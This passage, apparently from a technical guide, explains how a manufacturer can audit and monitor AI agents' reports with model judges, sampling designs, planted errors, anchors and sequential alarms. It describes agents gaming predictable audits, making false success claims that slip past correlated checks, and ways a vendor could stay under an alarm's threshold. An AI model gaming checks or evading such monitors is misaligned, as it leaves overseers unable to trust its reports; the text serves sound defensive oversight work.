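Stratifying is more useful for finding faults concentrated in one group. If 1,000 of the 10,000 reports concern private companies that publish few accounts, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 of them. An acceptance rate near 50% in that group would then have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 60 audits in the group, the margin would be about 13 points. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026), quality fell slightly in one topic, and the weaker judge that scored every item could not detect the fall. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even with 30% of the items going to a stronger judge, but one that tracked each topic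 separately could.

*Active sampling* gives each report its own chance of being audited. The manufacturer might audit 10% of the reports that look suspicious and 1% of the others. A plain average of the results would make the vendor look too bad, so the manufacturer has to weight each audited report by the inverse of its chance of selection. A correction in the suspicious group then counts ten times, and one in the other group counts a hundred times.

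*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that, for this kind of estimate, the best probability of auditing a report is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. Reports that the judge is four times as likely to get wrong should therefore be audited only twice as often. Suppose the judge is wrong on 64% of 2,000 reports and on 16% of the other 8,000. Auditing the first group at 3.3% and the second at 1.7%, instead of everything at 2%, reduces by 10% the part of the variance that depends on the judge's errors.

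That is a modest saving, even though the manufacturer knows exactly where the judge is weak. Yin and colleagues obtained narrower intervals with active sampling than with uniform sampling in simulations on survey and protein data. But Yitao Li cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that adaptive sampling guided by uncertainty is eventually no better than a fixed sampling rate for prediction-powered averages. In practice, the benefit of active sampling probably depends on how well someone can predict the judge's mistakes, and stratifying by a few obvious features may be enough.

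The manufacturer can save more checks when it wants to know whether a new agent is worse than the old one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses trusted checks only on cases where two versions of a model give different answers, since identical answers can't change the comparison. If the two agents reach the same conclusion on 9,000 suppliers, the manufacturer needs to sample only from the remaining 1,000. This works for a simple verdict such as "safe" or "risky", but two reports with the same verdict can still differ in value if the buyers also care about the reasoning.

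A model judge can direct audits to the disagreements that look suspicious. *Pay Only for Disagreement* shows that the resulting interval stays valid even if the judge is biased or hostile, provided that each audit is chosen before anyone knows the expert's verdict and every disagreement has some minimum chance of being audited. Under these conditions, a bad judge wastes audits but doesn't distort the result. Without the minimum, the manufacturer would never learn about faults in cases the judge rates as safe.

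### Why audits must be unpredictable

All these calculations assume that a report's chance of an audit doesn't affect its quality. If the vendor knows that the analyst audits the first 200 reports each year, it can write those with care and rush the rest. The analyst might then accept 95% of the sample while half of the other reports are unusable, and no formula could recover the overall share of usable reports from the audit results. Su (2026) writes in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that predictable audits are equivalent to no audit if an agent is gaming the measure.

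The manufacturer should therefore draw the sample after the vendor has delivered the work, using random numbers that the vendor can't see. Reports meant for an audit should also look the same to the agent as any others, with no special file names or tools. The manufacturer can tell the vendor the overall audit rate, and doing so can even discourage carelessness. If a careless report saves the vendor $100 and 2% of reports get an audit that would expose the carelessness, a penalty above $5,000 makes carelessness unprofitable on average.

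### Outcomes that arrive late

An analyst's verdict is still a prediction about the supplier. The manufacturer wants to know how the reports affect its losses, but finding out would take a year, which is a long time to wait before choosing an agent. Economists have the same problem with job training, whose effect on careers may take a decade to appear. Susan Athey and her colleagues developed the *surrogate index* for such cases. It combines several early outcomes to predict the late one, using past cases where both are known.

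Suppose the manufacturer's records show that contracts with a late delivery in the first three months lost an average of $11,000 over the year, while other contracts lost $1,000. The manufacturer now assigns suppliers at random to agent A or agent B and follows the reports' advice. After three months, 20% of the contracts based on agent A's reports have had a late delivery, compared with 14% for agent B. The index predicts an average loss of 0.2 × $11,000 + 0.8 × $1,000, or $3,000, for agent A and $2,400 for agent B. The manufacturer can therefore estimate, nine months before the year ends, that using agent B instead of agent A saves $600 per contract.

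This estimate is right only if the choice of agent affects the year's losses solely through the early outcomes in the index. If agent B is also better at spotting frauds that come to light in the tenth month, the index will miss that advantage. The relationship in the old records must also still apply. Those records cover only suppliers that the manufacturer kept, so they may be a poor guide if a new agent recommends the kinds of companies the manufacturer used to reject. Adding more early outcomes, such as overdue invoices or a falling credit rating, makes the first condition more plausible but doesn't guarantee the second.

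Both conditions become much less plausible once someone targets the surrogate, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. If the manufacturer pays its vendor for reducing late deliveries, the vendor may favour suppliers that promise later delivery dates. The share of contracts with a late delivery could fall from 14% to 5%, and the index would then predict a loss of only $1,500. But the parts would arrive no sooner, and the real loss might still be $2,400. The manufacturer would do better to leave the index out of the vendor's contract and compare the index's predictions with actual losses as they become known.

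### A bound on gaming

So far, the audits have served to measure the gap. The manufacturer also wants to stop false claims from getting through, and might use several checks on every report for that purpose. Su derives a bound for such a system. If check k detects a false claim with probability s_k and the checks fail independently, the chance that a false claim escapes all of them is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K).

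For example, if a script catches 60% of false claims, a model judge 50% and a second judge 40%, a false claim has a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) of escaping all three. Random audits add very little to this detection. A perfect analyst who reads 2% of the reports lowers that chance only to 11.8%.

Su presents the product as a limit on the gaming rate, which he defines as the share of claimed successes that are false. However, his proof limits the chance that a false claim goes undetected. Suppose an agent claims success on 1,000 reports and 900 of the claims are false. If the checks miss 12% of the false claims, 108 are accepted along with the 100 true ones, so 52% of the accepted reports are false. The share would be low only if the risk of being caught kept the agent from making most of the false claims.

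Independence is an even stronger assumption, because model judges tend to miss the same faults. An agent that optimises against the checks also doesn't produce false claims at random. If every check misses the same kind of false claim, the agent can learn to make only false claims of that kind, and all of them will go undetected, whatever the average miss rates were. Su concedes that the assumption fails if an agent can influence which check it faces, and leaves agents' strategic responses to verification for future work.

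The paper's own evidence is inconclusive. In 240 runs with real models on 60 tasks, the agents almost never claimed a success they hadn't achieved, so there was hardly any gaming to limit. In Su's simulation, the full system of incentives and checks reduced the gaming rate from 33% to 11.5%, but removing the multi-metric review, the component meant to put the theorem into practice, raised the rate only to 11.7%.

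A manufacturer can measure the joint miss rate instead of multiplying the miss rates of the individual checks. It could mix 60 reports with known faults into its usual reports and count how many get past every check. If none did, the miss rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, but it would account for any correlation between the checks.

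### How far to trust the trusted checks

Every estimate in this section treats the analyst's verdict as correct. If she wrongly accepts 10% of bad reports and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, her acceptance rate of 54% would mean that about 52% of the reports are good. More audits would not remove this small error, because they would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Having a second analyst repeat some of the audits would at least show how often the two disagree.

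Reference scores may not come from a person. In Wahi's test of code-quality judges, a model supplied most of them, so, as he acknowledges, his agreement figures mostly measure how well one model matches another. If both models overlook the same faults, the judge looks more accurate than it is. The judge can also look too accurate if the analyst sees its mark before she starts and lets it influence her, so the manufacturer should hide the mark until she has finished.

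Analysts increasingly use AI for the audit itself, which gives them a reason to do less of the checking themselves. Suppose an AI assistant proposes a verdict on each report and is wrong 10% of the time. A careful check costs the analyst $240 worth of effort and catches every mistake, while copying the proposal costs her nothing. If the manufacturer pays a bonus for each correct verdict, a careful check raises her chance of earning it from 90% to 100%, so checking is worthwhile for her only if the bonus exceeds $2,400. If the assistant were wrong only 1% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed $24,000, and the manufacturer would owe it on nearly every report even if she copied every proposal without reading the reports.

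Yin and colleagues, building on work by Bastani and Cachon, call this incentive collapse. They prove that it affects any payment based only on the accuracy of the finished verdicts, including payment based on random spot checks. For a simple bonus, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the assistant's error rate. For more complicated schemes, the minimum they prove grows much more slowly. If the analyst is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it doubles when p falls from 10% to 1%. A more complicated contract might therefore cost far less than the simple bonus, although its cost would still rise without limit as p approaches zero.

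The proposed remedy is to plant errors. In a small share of reports, the manufacturer has the assistant propose a verdict the manufacturer knows is wrong, and pays the analyst a bonus for correcting it. At a 5% rate, a bonus just above $4,800 makes careful work worthwhile, since 0.05 × $4,800 is $240. The average cost is about $240 per report and doesn't rise as the assistant improves. In simulations, combining planted errors with active sampling reduced the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%. But the simulated workers responded to pay exactly as assumed, while real analysts also care about their reputation, get tired and may not calculate the odds.

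Planted errors also help measure the quality of the audit. Suppose 60 of the planted errors are proposals to accept a bad report, and the analyst corrects 45 of them, or 75%. If she misses natural faults at the same rate and never rejects a good report, her rejection rate of 46% implies that about 61% of the vendor's reports are bad, which leaves 39% good instead of 54%. This adjustment depends on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. Reusing the assistant's real mistakes that someone later corrected makes the planted errors more realistic, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

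## Tracking the gap over time

The manufacturer estimated from its 200 audits that the new vendor's false acceptance rate was 35%. That figure describes one batch of reports, written by one version of the agents and marked by one version of the judge. A few months later, the vendor may have moved its agents to another model, and the judge's provider may have updated the judge without notice. Extra audits of the original batch would narrow the interval around the 35% estimate, but they wouldn't detect the effects of such changes. The manufacturer has to keep auditing current work, and it needs a rule for deciding when new results are bad enough to act on.

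### Sources of drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the agents, the judge, the tasks or the standard that makes earlier estimates of the proxy gap wrong. The table lists adaptation to the measure separately from other changes in the agents because adaptation can raise the marks without improving the reports.

| What changes | Example | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | The vendor switches to a new model | The old and new agents report on the same suppliers, and the analyst audits both |
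| The tasks | More of the suppliers are private companies | The false acceptance rate within each kind of supplier, then and now |
| The judge | Its provider updates the model | The current judge marks old reports again |
| The standard | The analyst starts rejecting reports that don't name the supplier's plants | The analyst assesses old reports again without seeing her earlier verdicts |
| Adaptation to the measure | The vendor rewrites its agents' instructions to raise their marks | The judge's marks against a measure that the vendor never used |

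A change in the mix of tasks is easy to mistake for a decline in the agents' performance. Suppose 30% of the accepted reports on public companies are bad, and 60% of those on private companies. If a sixth of accepted reports concern private companies, the overall false acceptance rate is 35%. If that share grows to half, the rate rises to 45%, even though the agents and the judge work as before. Measuring the rate separately for each group would show that neither rate had changed.

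Research on monitoring therefore separates changes in a model's performance from changes in its inputs, as *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) notes. But in either case, the manufacturer has more bad reports in use. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should sound only when errors rise by more than a set tolerance, not whenever the inputs change. The manufacturer can look for the cause afterwards.

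A change in the analyst's standard is harder to detect because her own verdicts are the reference. If she reassesses 50 old reports and reverses ten verdicts, she may just be inconsistent, in which case about half the reversals should go in each direction. If nine of the ten went from acceptance to rejection, she has probably become stricter, because chance alone would produce at least nine such reversals only about 1% of the time.

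### A fixed judge with a new agent

A company could keep the same judge and instructions for years, hoping for comparable marks. Jiapeng Li's study of coding agents, which showed the danger of reusing an old agent's error rates, also measured how much a fixed judge's errors depend on the agent. It covered 35 public entries to SWE-bench that used the same simple agent software with different models or settings. Three model judges read each agent's patches for the same 250 issues.

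The judges' error rates varied widely from agent to agent. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's, with a median of 40%. The other two judges had medians of about 66% and even wider ranges. All three were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a more successful agent. When Li compared failed patches for the same issue, the judges accepted those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The pattern was therefore not due to stronger agents failing on different issues.

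A follow-up with eight agents built on different software, OpenHands, found differences of 18 to 28 points. It used the same issues and judges, so it is only partly independent. The tests could also explain the differences if they wrongly fail good patches more often when a strong agent wrote them. Li used another model to review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. Its reviews contradicted the test result for 23% of them, but no more often for stronger agents. This is some evidence against that explanation, although the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the judges.

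The effect on a comparison between two versions follows from a short formula. Let J be the judge's pass rate for the old agent's good work minus its pass rate for the old agent's bad work. Then

judged difference = J × true difference + δ,

where δ is the part of the change in the pass rate that comes from the judge making different errors on the new agent's work. In the supplier audit, J was 0.35, so if a new agent were five points better and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the pass rate would rise by less than two points.

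Now suppose the new agent is no better, but the judge passes 70% of its bad reports instead of 61%. The pass rate rises from 80% to 84%, while the false acceptance rate rises from 35% to 38%. A manager who watched only the pass rate would see an improvement, even though a larger share of the accepted reports would be bad. This distortion matters more when two versions are close in quality, because the true difference between them then has little effect on the pass rate.

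In Li's data, changes in the judges' errors favoured the newer version by 6.8 points on average. The shrinking effect of J offset some of that, leaving a net bias of 2.8 points. In one case, a change of settings and software for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate on the tests by 0.4 points, but two judges reported improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In eight of 60 comparisons, a judge found a significant improvement that the test results could not confirm. Some of those improvements may be real, since the newer version also did better on the tests in six of the eight.

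The bias can also favour the weaker agent. On a benchmark of retail customer-service conversations, GPT-4o's success rate was nine points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points higher. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude often did both, and GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The benchmark checked only the final state of the database, so the judge was applying a stricter standard. A company might prefer that standard, but the judge's scores would be a poor guide to the result the benchmark measures.

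Li also tested whether the judges were more lenient towards stronger coding agents because they believed the agents' own accounts of their work. The judges saw some patches with the agent's final message and some without. Adding the message changed the acceptance rate for failed patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of these effects was statistically significant. Longer or more persuasive self-assessments might still matter, but this experiment does not explain the leniency.

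### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the analyst audits ten randomly chosen accepted reports a week, and the manufacturer wants to know if the false acceptance rate has risen above 35%. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if a manager runs it once, on a sample whose size they chose in advance. Repeating the test every week raises the chance of at least one false alarm.

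Ten tests that each used entirely new data would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on accumulating data overlap, so the chance grows more slowly. For a standard two-sided test repeated at equal intervals, it is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

Yitao Li measured the problem in a system that monitored a model judge. In 1,200-item runs where nothing changed, an ordinary test on a moving window of recent results, repeated after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. Making each test much stricter would reduce the false alarms, but Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the usual corrections are too conservative because they don't account for the overlap between tests.

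### An alarm that is valid at every look

A better method keeps a running score of the evidence. The score starts at 1, and each audit multiplies it by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that audit's result if the false acceptance rate is 50%, divided by its probability if the rate is 35%. A bad report multiplies the score by 0.50/0.35, or 1.43, and a good one by 0.50/0.65, or 0.77.

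If the true rate is 35%, the average factor is

0.35 × 1.43 + 0.65 × 0.77 = 1.

The score then behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, which can rise or fall but on average stays the same. If the true rate is below 35%, the game is unfavourable to the gambler. Under Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

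This works for the same reason that a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If he stopped as soon as he had 20 and his chance of getting there were higher than 5%, his average wealth on stopping would exceed 0.05 × 20, or 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The argument holds however often anyone looks at the score, so the manufacturer can check it after every audit and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

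To find how long a real alarm takes, add the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying. If the true rate has risen to 50%, the score's logarithm grows on average by

0.5 × log 1.43 + 0.5 × log 0.77 = 0.047

per audit. It has to reach log 20, or 3.0, which takes about 64 audited acceptances, or six to seven weeks at ten a week. Luck has a large effect on this figure. About one alarm in ten would come within two weeks, and one in ten would take three months or longer.

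| True false acceptance rate | Average growth of the score's logarithm per audit | Audits until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.046 | At most a 5% chance of ever sounding |
| 40% | −0.015 | Less than a 40% chance of ever sounding |
| 45% | 0.016 | About 185 |
| 50% | 0.047 | About 64 |
| 60% | 0.109 | About 27 |

The alarm is slow or silent for small increases because the manufacturer built it to detect a rate of 50%. Replacing 50% with 42% in the likelihood ratio would make the alarm better at detecting small increases but slower to detect large ones. The manufacturer could also run both versions and average their scores. The average is still a fair game when the rate is 35%, so the same threshold applies.

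Separate alarms for different groups need higher thresholds. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% across five kinds of supplier, each group's score has to reach 100, which takes about 98 audits at a true rate of 50%. With ten audits a week spread evenly, each group gets two, so an alarm would take almost a year. The manufacturer therefore has to limit separate alarms to a few groups that matter, or pay for more audits.

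A long period with a low rate also delays the alarm. If the rate is 20% for the first 100 audits, the score becomes so small that, after a rise to 50%, it takes about 290 extra audits to return to 1. One solution is to reset the score to 1 every quarter and accept a false-alarm risk of at most 5% in each. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another, which is to start a new test at every audit and raise an alarm when any test reaches the threshold. The guarantee then applies to the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 1,000 audits, or about two years, with a threshold of 1,000. However, detecting a rate of 50% takes about 146 audits instead of 64.

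### Adding the judge's marks to the monitor

The score above uses only the analyst's verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also uses a judge's marks on unaudited work. Each week, the manufacturer would use prediction-powered inference to estimate the share of bad reports. The monitor averages these weekly estimates and calculates a lower confidence limit that stays valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm when that limit exceeds an upper limit on the original share by more than a chosen tolerance.

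Using an upper limit for the original rate guards against false alarms caused by error in the 35% estimate, which came from 160 audited acceptances and has a standard error of 3.8 points. If the vendor's true rate had been 39% all along, the simpler alarm would have up to a 26% chance of sounding even though nothing had changed. That is acceptable if 35% is the most the manufacturer will tolerate, but not if it wants to know whether the work has become worse.

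As with a single estimate, an inaccurate judge doesn't invalidate the result, but the manufacturer can use only earlier weeks' data to decide how much weight to give the judge each week. Methods that use no trusted checks need assumptions about the model's accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues say are difficult to validate. They report faster and more accurate detection than with earlier methods in their experiments on image classification, language models and telecommunications.

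If the manufacturer monitored only accepted reports, the judge would be less useful because they would all have the same passing grade. The manufacturer would need a finer score or a second judge to tell them apart.

The monitor also averages over the whole period since it began, so it responds more slowly the longer it runs. Suppose the share of bad reports is 35% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 50%. After ten more weeks, the average is only 38%. With a tolerance of five points, the true average would take 20 weeks from the jump to reach the limit, even if the analyst checked every report. The manufacturer could restart the monitor each quarter, as with the simpler alarm.

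### Telling a changed judge from a worse agent

Many companies can't afford weekly expert audits, so they use an expensive model judge as the reference for a cheaper one. If the expensive judge's marks fall, either the work has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Yitao Li proposes distinguishing the two with *anchors*, items that people label before monitoring begins and that the current judge marks again from time to time. The items and their labels never change, so a systematic change in the difference between the judge's marks and the labels has to come from the judge.

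The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge marks every anchor on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference between its marks and the human labels is the baseline.
2. During monitoring, the judge marks a randomly chosen anchor after every fifth ordinary item.
3. One score collects evidence that the judge's marks on the anchors have moved from the baseline, and another that the quality of ordinary work has fallen.
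4. If the anchor score reaches its threshold first, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the score for ordinary work does so first, the system waits for a set number of items, called the guard window. An anchor alarm within that window still means a changed judge. Otherwise the verdict is that the work became worse.

The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the marks on ordinary work, and may trigger that alarm first.

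Both scores work like the likelihood-ratio score. A likelihood ratio for a pass-or-fail result can be written as 1 + λ(x − 0.35), where x is 1 for a bad report and 0 for a good one. With λ at 0.66, this gives the same factors of 1.43 and 0.77. For the anchors, Li replaces x with the difference between the judge's mark and the human label, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and replaces 0.35 with the baseline for that difference. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results, so the average factor is still 1 when the judge hasn't changed.

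Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, running each condition 60 times and introducing a change after the first 300 items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, it gave slightly higher marks on most criteria. With 200 anchors, the monitor detected the replacement in all 60 runs on the answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically about 500 items after the change.

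A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test of attribution because it could look like a decline in quality. Li ran 120 trials with this prompt on each dataset, and half of the trials also included a real decline. On the chatbot answers, the monitor attributed the change to the work instead of the judge in 29 trials with a guard window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the new prompt lowered the marks more, the wider window reduced these errors from five to none.

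Using too few anchors can make the monitor's results misleading. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the monitor reported a change in the work in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. Even with the better settings, it missed 17 of 60 real declines in the chatbot answers. When both the judge and the work have changed, the monitor reports only the change in the judge, because the judge's marks are no longer reliable evidence about the work. A company that only fixed the judge could therefore miss a real decline in the work.

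An unchanged result on the anchors doesn't show that the judge is accurate on new work. Jiapeng Li points out that the anchors contain old outputs, so they can't reveal errors that a new agent's outputs cause. If the vendor's bad reports became more convincing, the judge would still mark the old reports exactly as before. If the standard changes, people also have to label the anchors again. The 200 audited reports would make good anchors for the manufacturer, but it would still need the weekly audits.

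### Late signals and unfinished follow-up

Signs of bad work also arrive after acceptance. Developers fix or reverse a merged change, and clients return a report. These signals cost little to collect, but recent work has had less time to produce them. Suppose the purchasing department receives 600 reports at the start of each month and sends back those in which it finds a fault. At the end of March, its records look like this:

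| Delivered | Returned in first month | Returned in second month | Returned in third month | Returned so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 (10%) |
| February | 30 | 18 | Not yet known | 48 (8%) |
| March | 30 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 30 (5%) |

The three groups have the same return rate at every age the manufacturer can compare, so the apparent improvement in the last column is not evidence that the reports have improved. To look for a trend, the manufacturer should compare returns within the first month, which are 5% in each group.

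Takerngsaksiri and colleagues dealt with this in their study of follow-up fixes by leaving out pull requests they could not observe for a full 30 days. That makes the groups comparable but loses the newest data, including 67 of the 130 merged pull requests by Claude Code. A seven-day count would be available three weeks earlier, but it would be noisier because only half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

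The Kaplan–Meier method, which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also used, counts each piece of work, including recent work, for as long as it has been observed. Buyers returned 90 of 1,800 reports in their first month, so they kept 95%. In the second month, they returned 36 of the 1,140 remaining reports from January and February, so they kept 96.8% of those. In the third, they returned 12 of January's remaining 552 and kept 97.8%. Multiplying the three shares gives 90%, so the estimated return rate within three months is 10%, the same as for January alone. With real data, the estimate would be more precise than January's because it uses more reports.

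The method assumes that newer reports will fail at the same rate at later ages as older ones did. If the March reports contain a new kind of fault that takes two months to appear, neither the Kaplan–Meier estimate nor the first-month comparison will show it yet. A change in how quickly people look for faults can also mislead. If buyers start reading reports on the day they arrive, first-month returns will rise even if the reports are no worse.

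The manufacturer can use late signals in the sequential alarm if it counts every report at the same age. A return is known as soon as it happens, but a report counts as good only after three months without one. If the manufacturer entered results as they became known, the first results would all be bad and the alarm would soon sound. It should instead enter each report as returned or not when the report is three months old. Supplier failures require a wait of at least a year, so they are more useful for checking whether returns and audits predict real losses than for raising an alarm.

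### Held-back and rotating measures

The manufacturer can check whether a vendor has adapted its agents to the judge by holding back a second measure that isn't used to set payment or design the agents. Suppose a clerk checks a small random sample of reports and finds that the share correctly identifying the supplier's plants stays at 60% over a year, while the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 90%. The reports may have improved in other ways, but the manufacturer has a good reason to audit them before paying more.

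A held-back measure loses its value once people start acting on it. If the manufacturer tries 20 sets of instructions and keeps the one that does best on the clerk's check, that result is partly luck. Future instructions will also tend to favour whatever the clerk looks for. The manufacturer should consult the measure rarely and replace it after using it to choose instructions.

Rotating measures makes it harder to adapt to any one of them. Suppose a trick raises a bad report's chance of passing from 60% to 90% with one judge but has no effect on two others. If the manufacturer picks one of the three at random after delivery, the trick raises the chance to only 70%. This protection disappears if all three judges share the weakness, as model judges often do. Rotating what the analyst examines may help more. She could trace plants in one sample and look for shared sources of raw materials in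 the next.

Changing the measure also makes earlier results hard to compare with later ones. If a new judge passes 75% of reports and the old one passed 80%, the difference may come from the judge or from the work. The manufacturer can run both judges on the same reports for a few weeks and audit some of those reports to estimate each judge's false acceptance rate.

*Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that runs groups of agents and automatically rotates its judge model. The software checks for warning signs, such as scores that rise faster than expected, and replaces the judge when the risk is medium. When the risk is high, it discards that round of scores and uses a new panel of judges. Bhardwaj reports no test of whether the warnings detect real gaming.

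Another of the system's thresholds also looks far too high. The system suspends a judge when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the judge's old and new marks, a measure of how much two distributions differ, exceeds 0.877. If the calculation uses natural logarithms, the largest possible value is 0.69, so the threshold could never be reached. If it uses logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1, but a judge whose pass rate fell from 80% to 20% would reach only 0.28 and would not be suspended.

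### What to do after an alarm

By the time an alarm sounds, the manufacturer will have used many of the reports. If the judge accepts 8,000 reports a year, it accepts about 1,000 in the six to seven weeks an alarm typically takes. At a false acceptance rate of 50%, about 500 of those are bad, 150 more than at 35%. The manufacturer can pause automatic acceptance for its largest contracts and have the analyst review recent reports on them before it knows the cause.

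The easiest diagnostic checks should come next. The judge can mark the anchors again in an afternoon, and existing records are enough to compare the mix of suppliers with last quarter's. If neither check explains the alarm, the analyst can reassess some old reports to see whether her standard has changed, and the vendor can run its previous agents on current suppliers. More than one thing may have changed, so the remaining checks are worth running even after one cause is found.

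The audits that triggered the alarm tend to overstate the new rate, because the monitor stops after an unusually bad run of results. The winning draft's mark was too high for a similar reason. The manufacturer should therefore estimate the new rate from a fresh random sample. If the judge or the agents have changed, it should also replace the old error rates and reset the score to 1.

Confirming that a new agent is slightly worse than the old one can be very expensive. Jiapeng Li calculates that if two versions get different results on a quarter of tasks, detecting a five-point difference 80% of the time requires about 778 audited pairs, or 613 with a reasonably good judge. At $240 per report, auditing both reports in all 778 pairs would cost the manufacturer about $373,000. When the suspected decline is small, returning to the previous agent may therefore cost less than finding out whether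 the decline is real. By the same formula, a 15-point difference requires only about 80 pairs. METR's data on five models were also too limited to establish whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was growing.

### When the monitor becomes a target

If an alarm costs the vendor money, the vendor has a reason to avoid alarms as well as bad reports. The sequential score tends to shrink at a false acceptance rate of 40%, so a vendor that knew the settings could let its rate rise from 35% to 40% and still have about a four-in-five chance of getting through a quarter without an alarm. It could also write careful reports early in the quarter to push the score down, and cut costs later. Keeping the settings secret and starting new tests at random times would help.

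People inside the manufacturer may have similar reasons. A manager who has promised the board a successful system can record a returned report as a "request for an update", which removes it from the count. He can also ask the analyst to be reasonable about minor faults, which will lower the false acceptance rate without any change in the reports. Someone who isn't responsible for the system's success should therefore choose the audit sample and keep the records, and a second analyst should repeat some of the audits.

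Anchors can become a target even if everyone is honest. After a judge alarm, an engineer may adjust the judge's instructions until its marks match the human labels on the anchors again. The instructions may then fit those 200 reports better than other reports, and the anchor score will stay low while the judge marks current work incorrectly. The engineer could adjust the instructions using half of the anchors and test them on the other half, but each further round makes the second half less independent. After a few rounds, the analyst has to label new reports.
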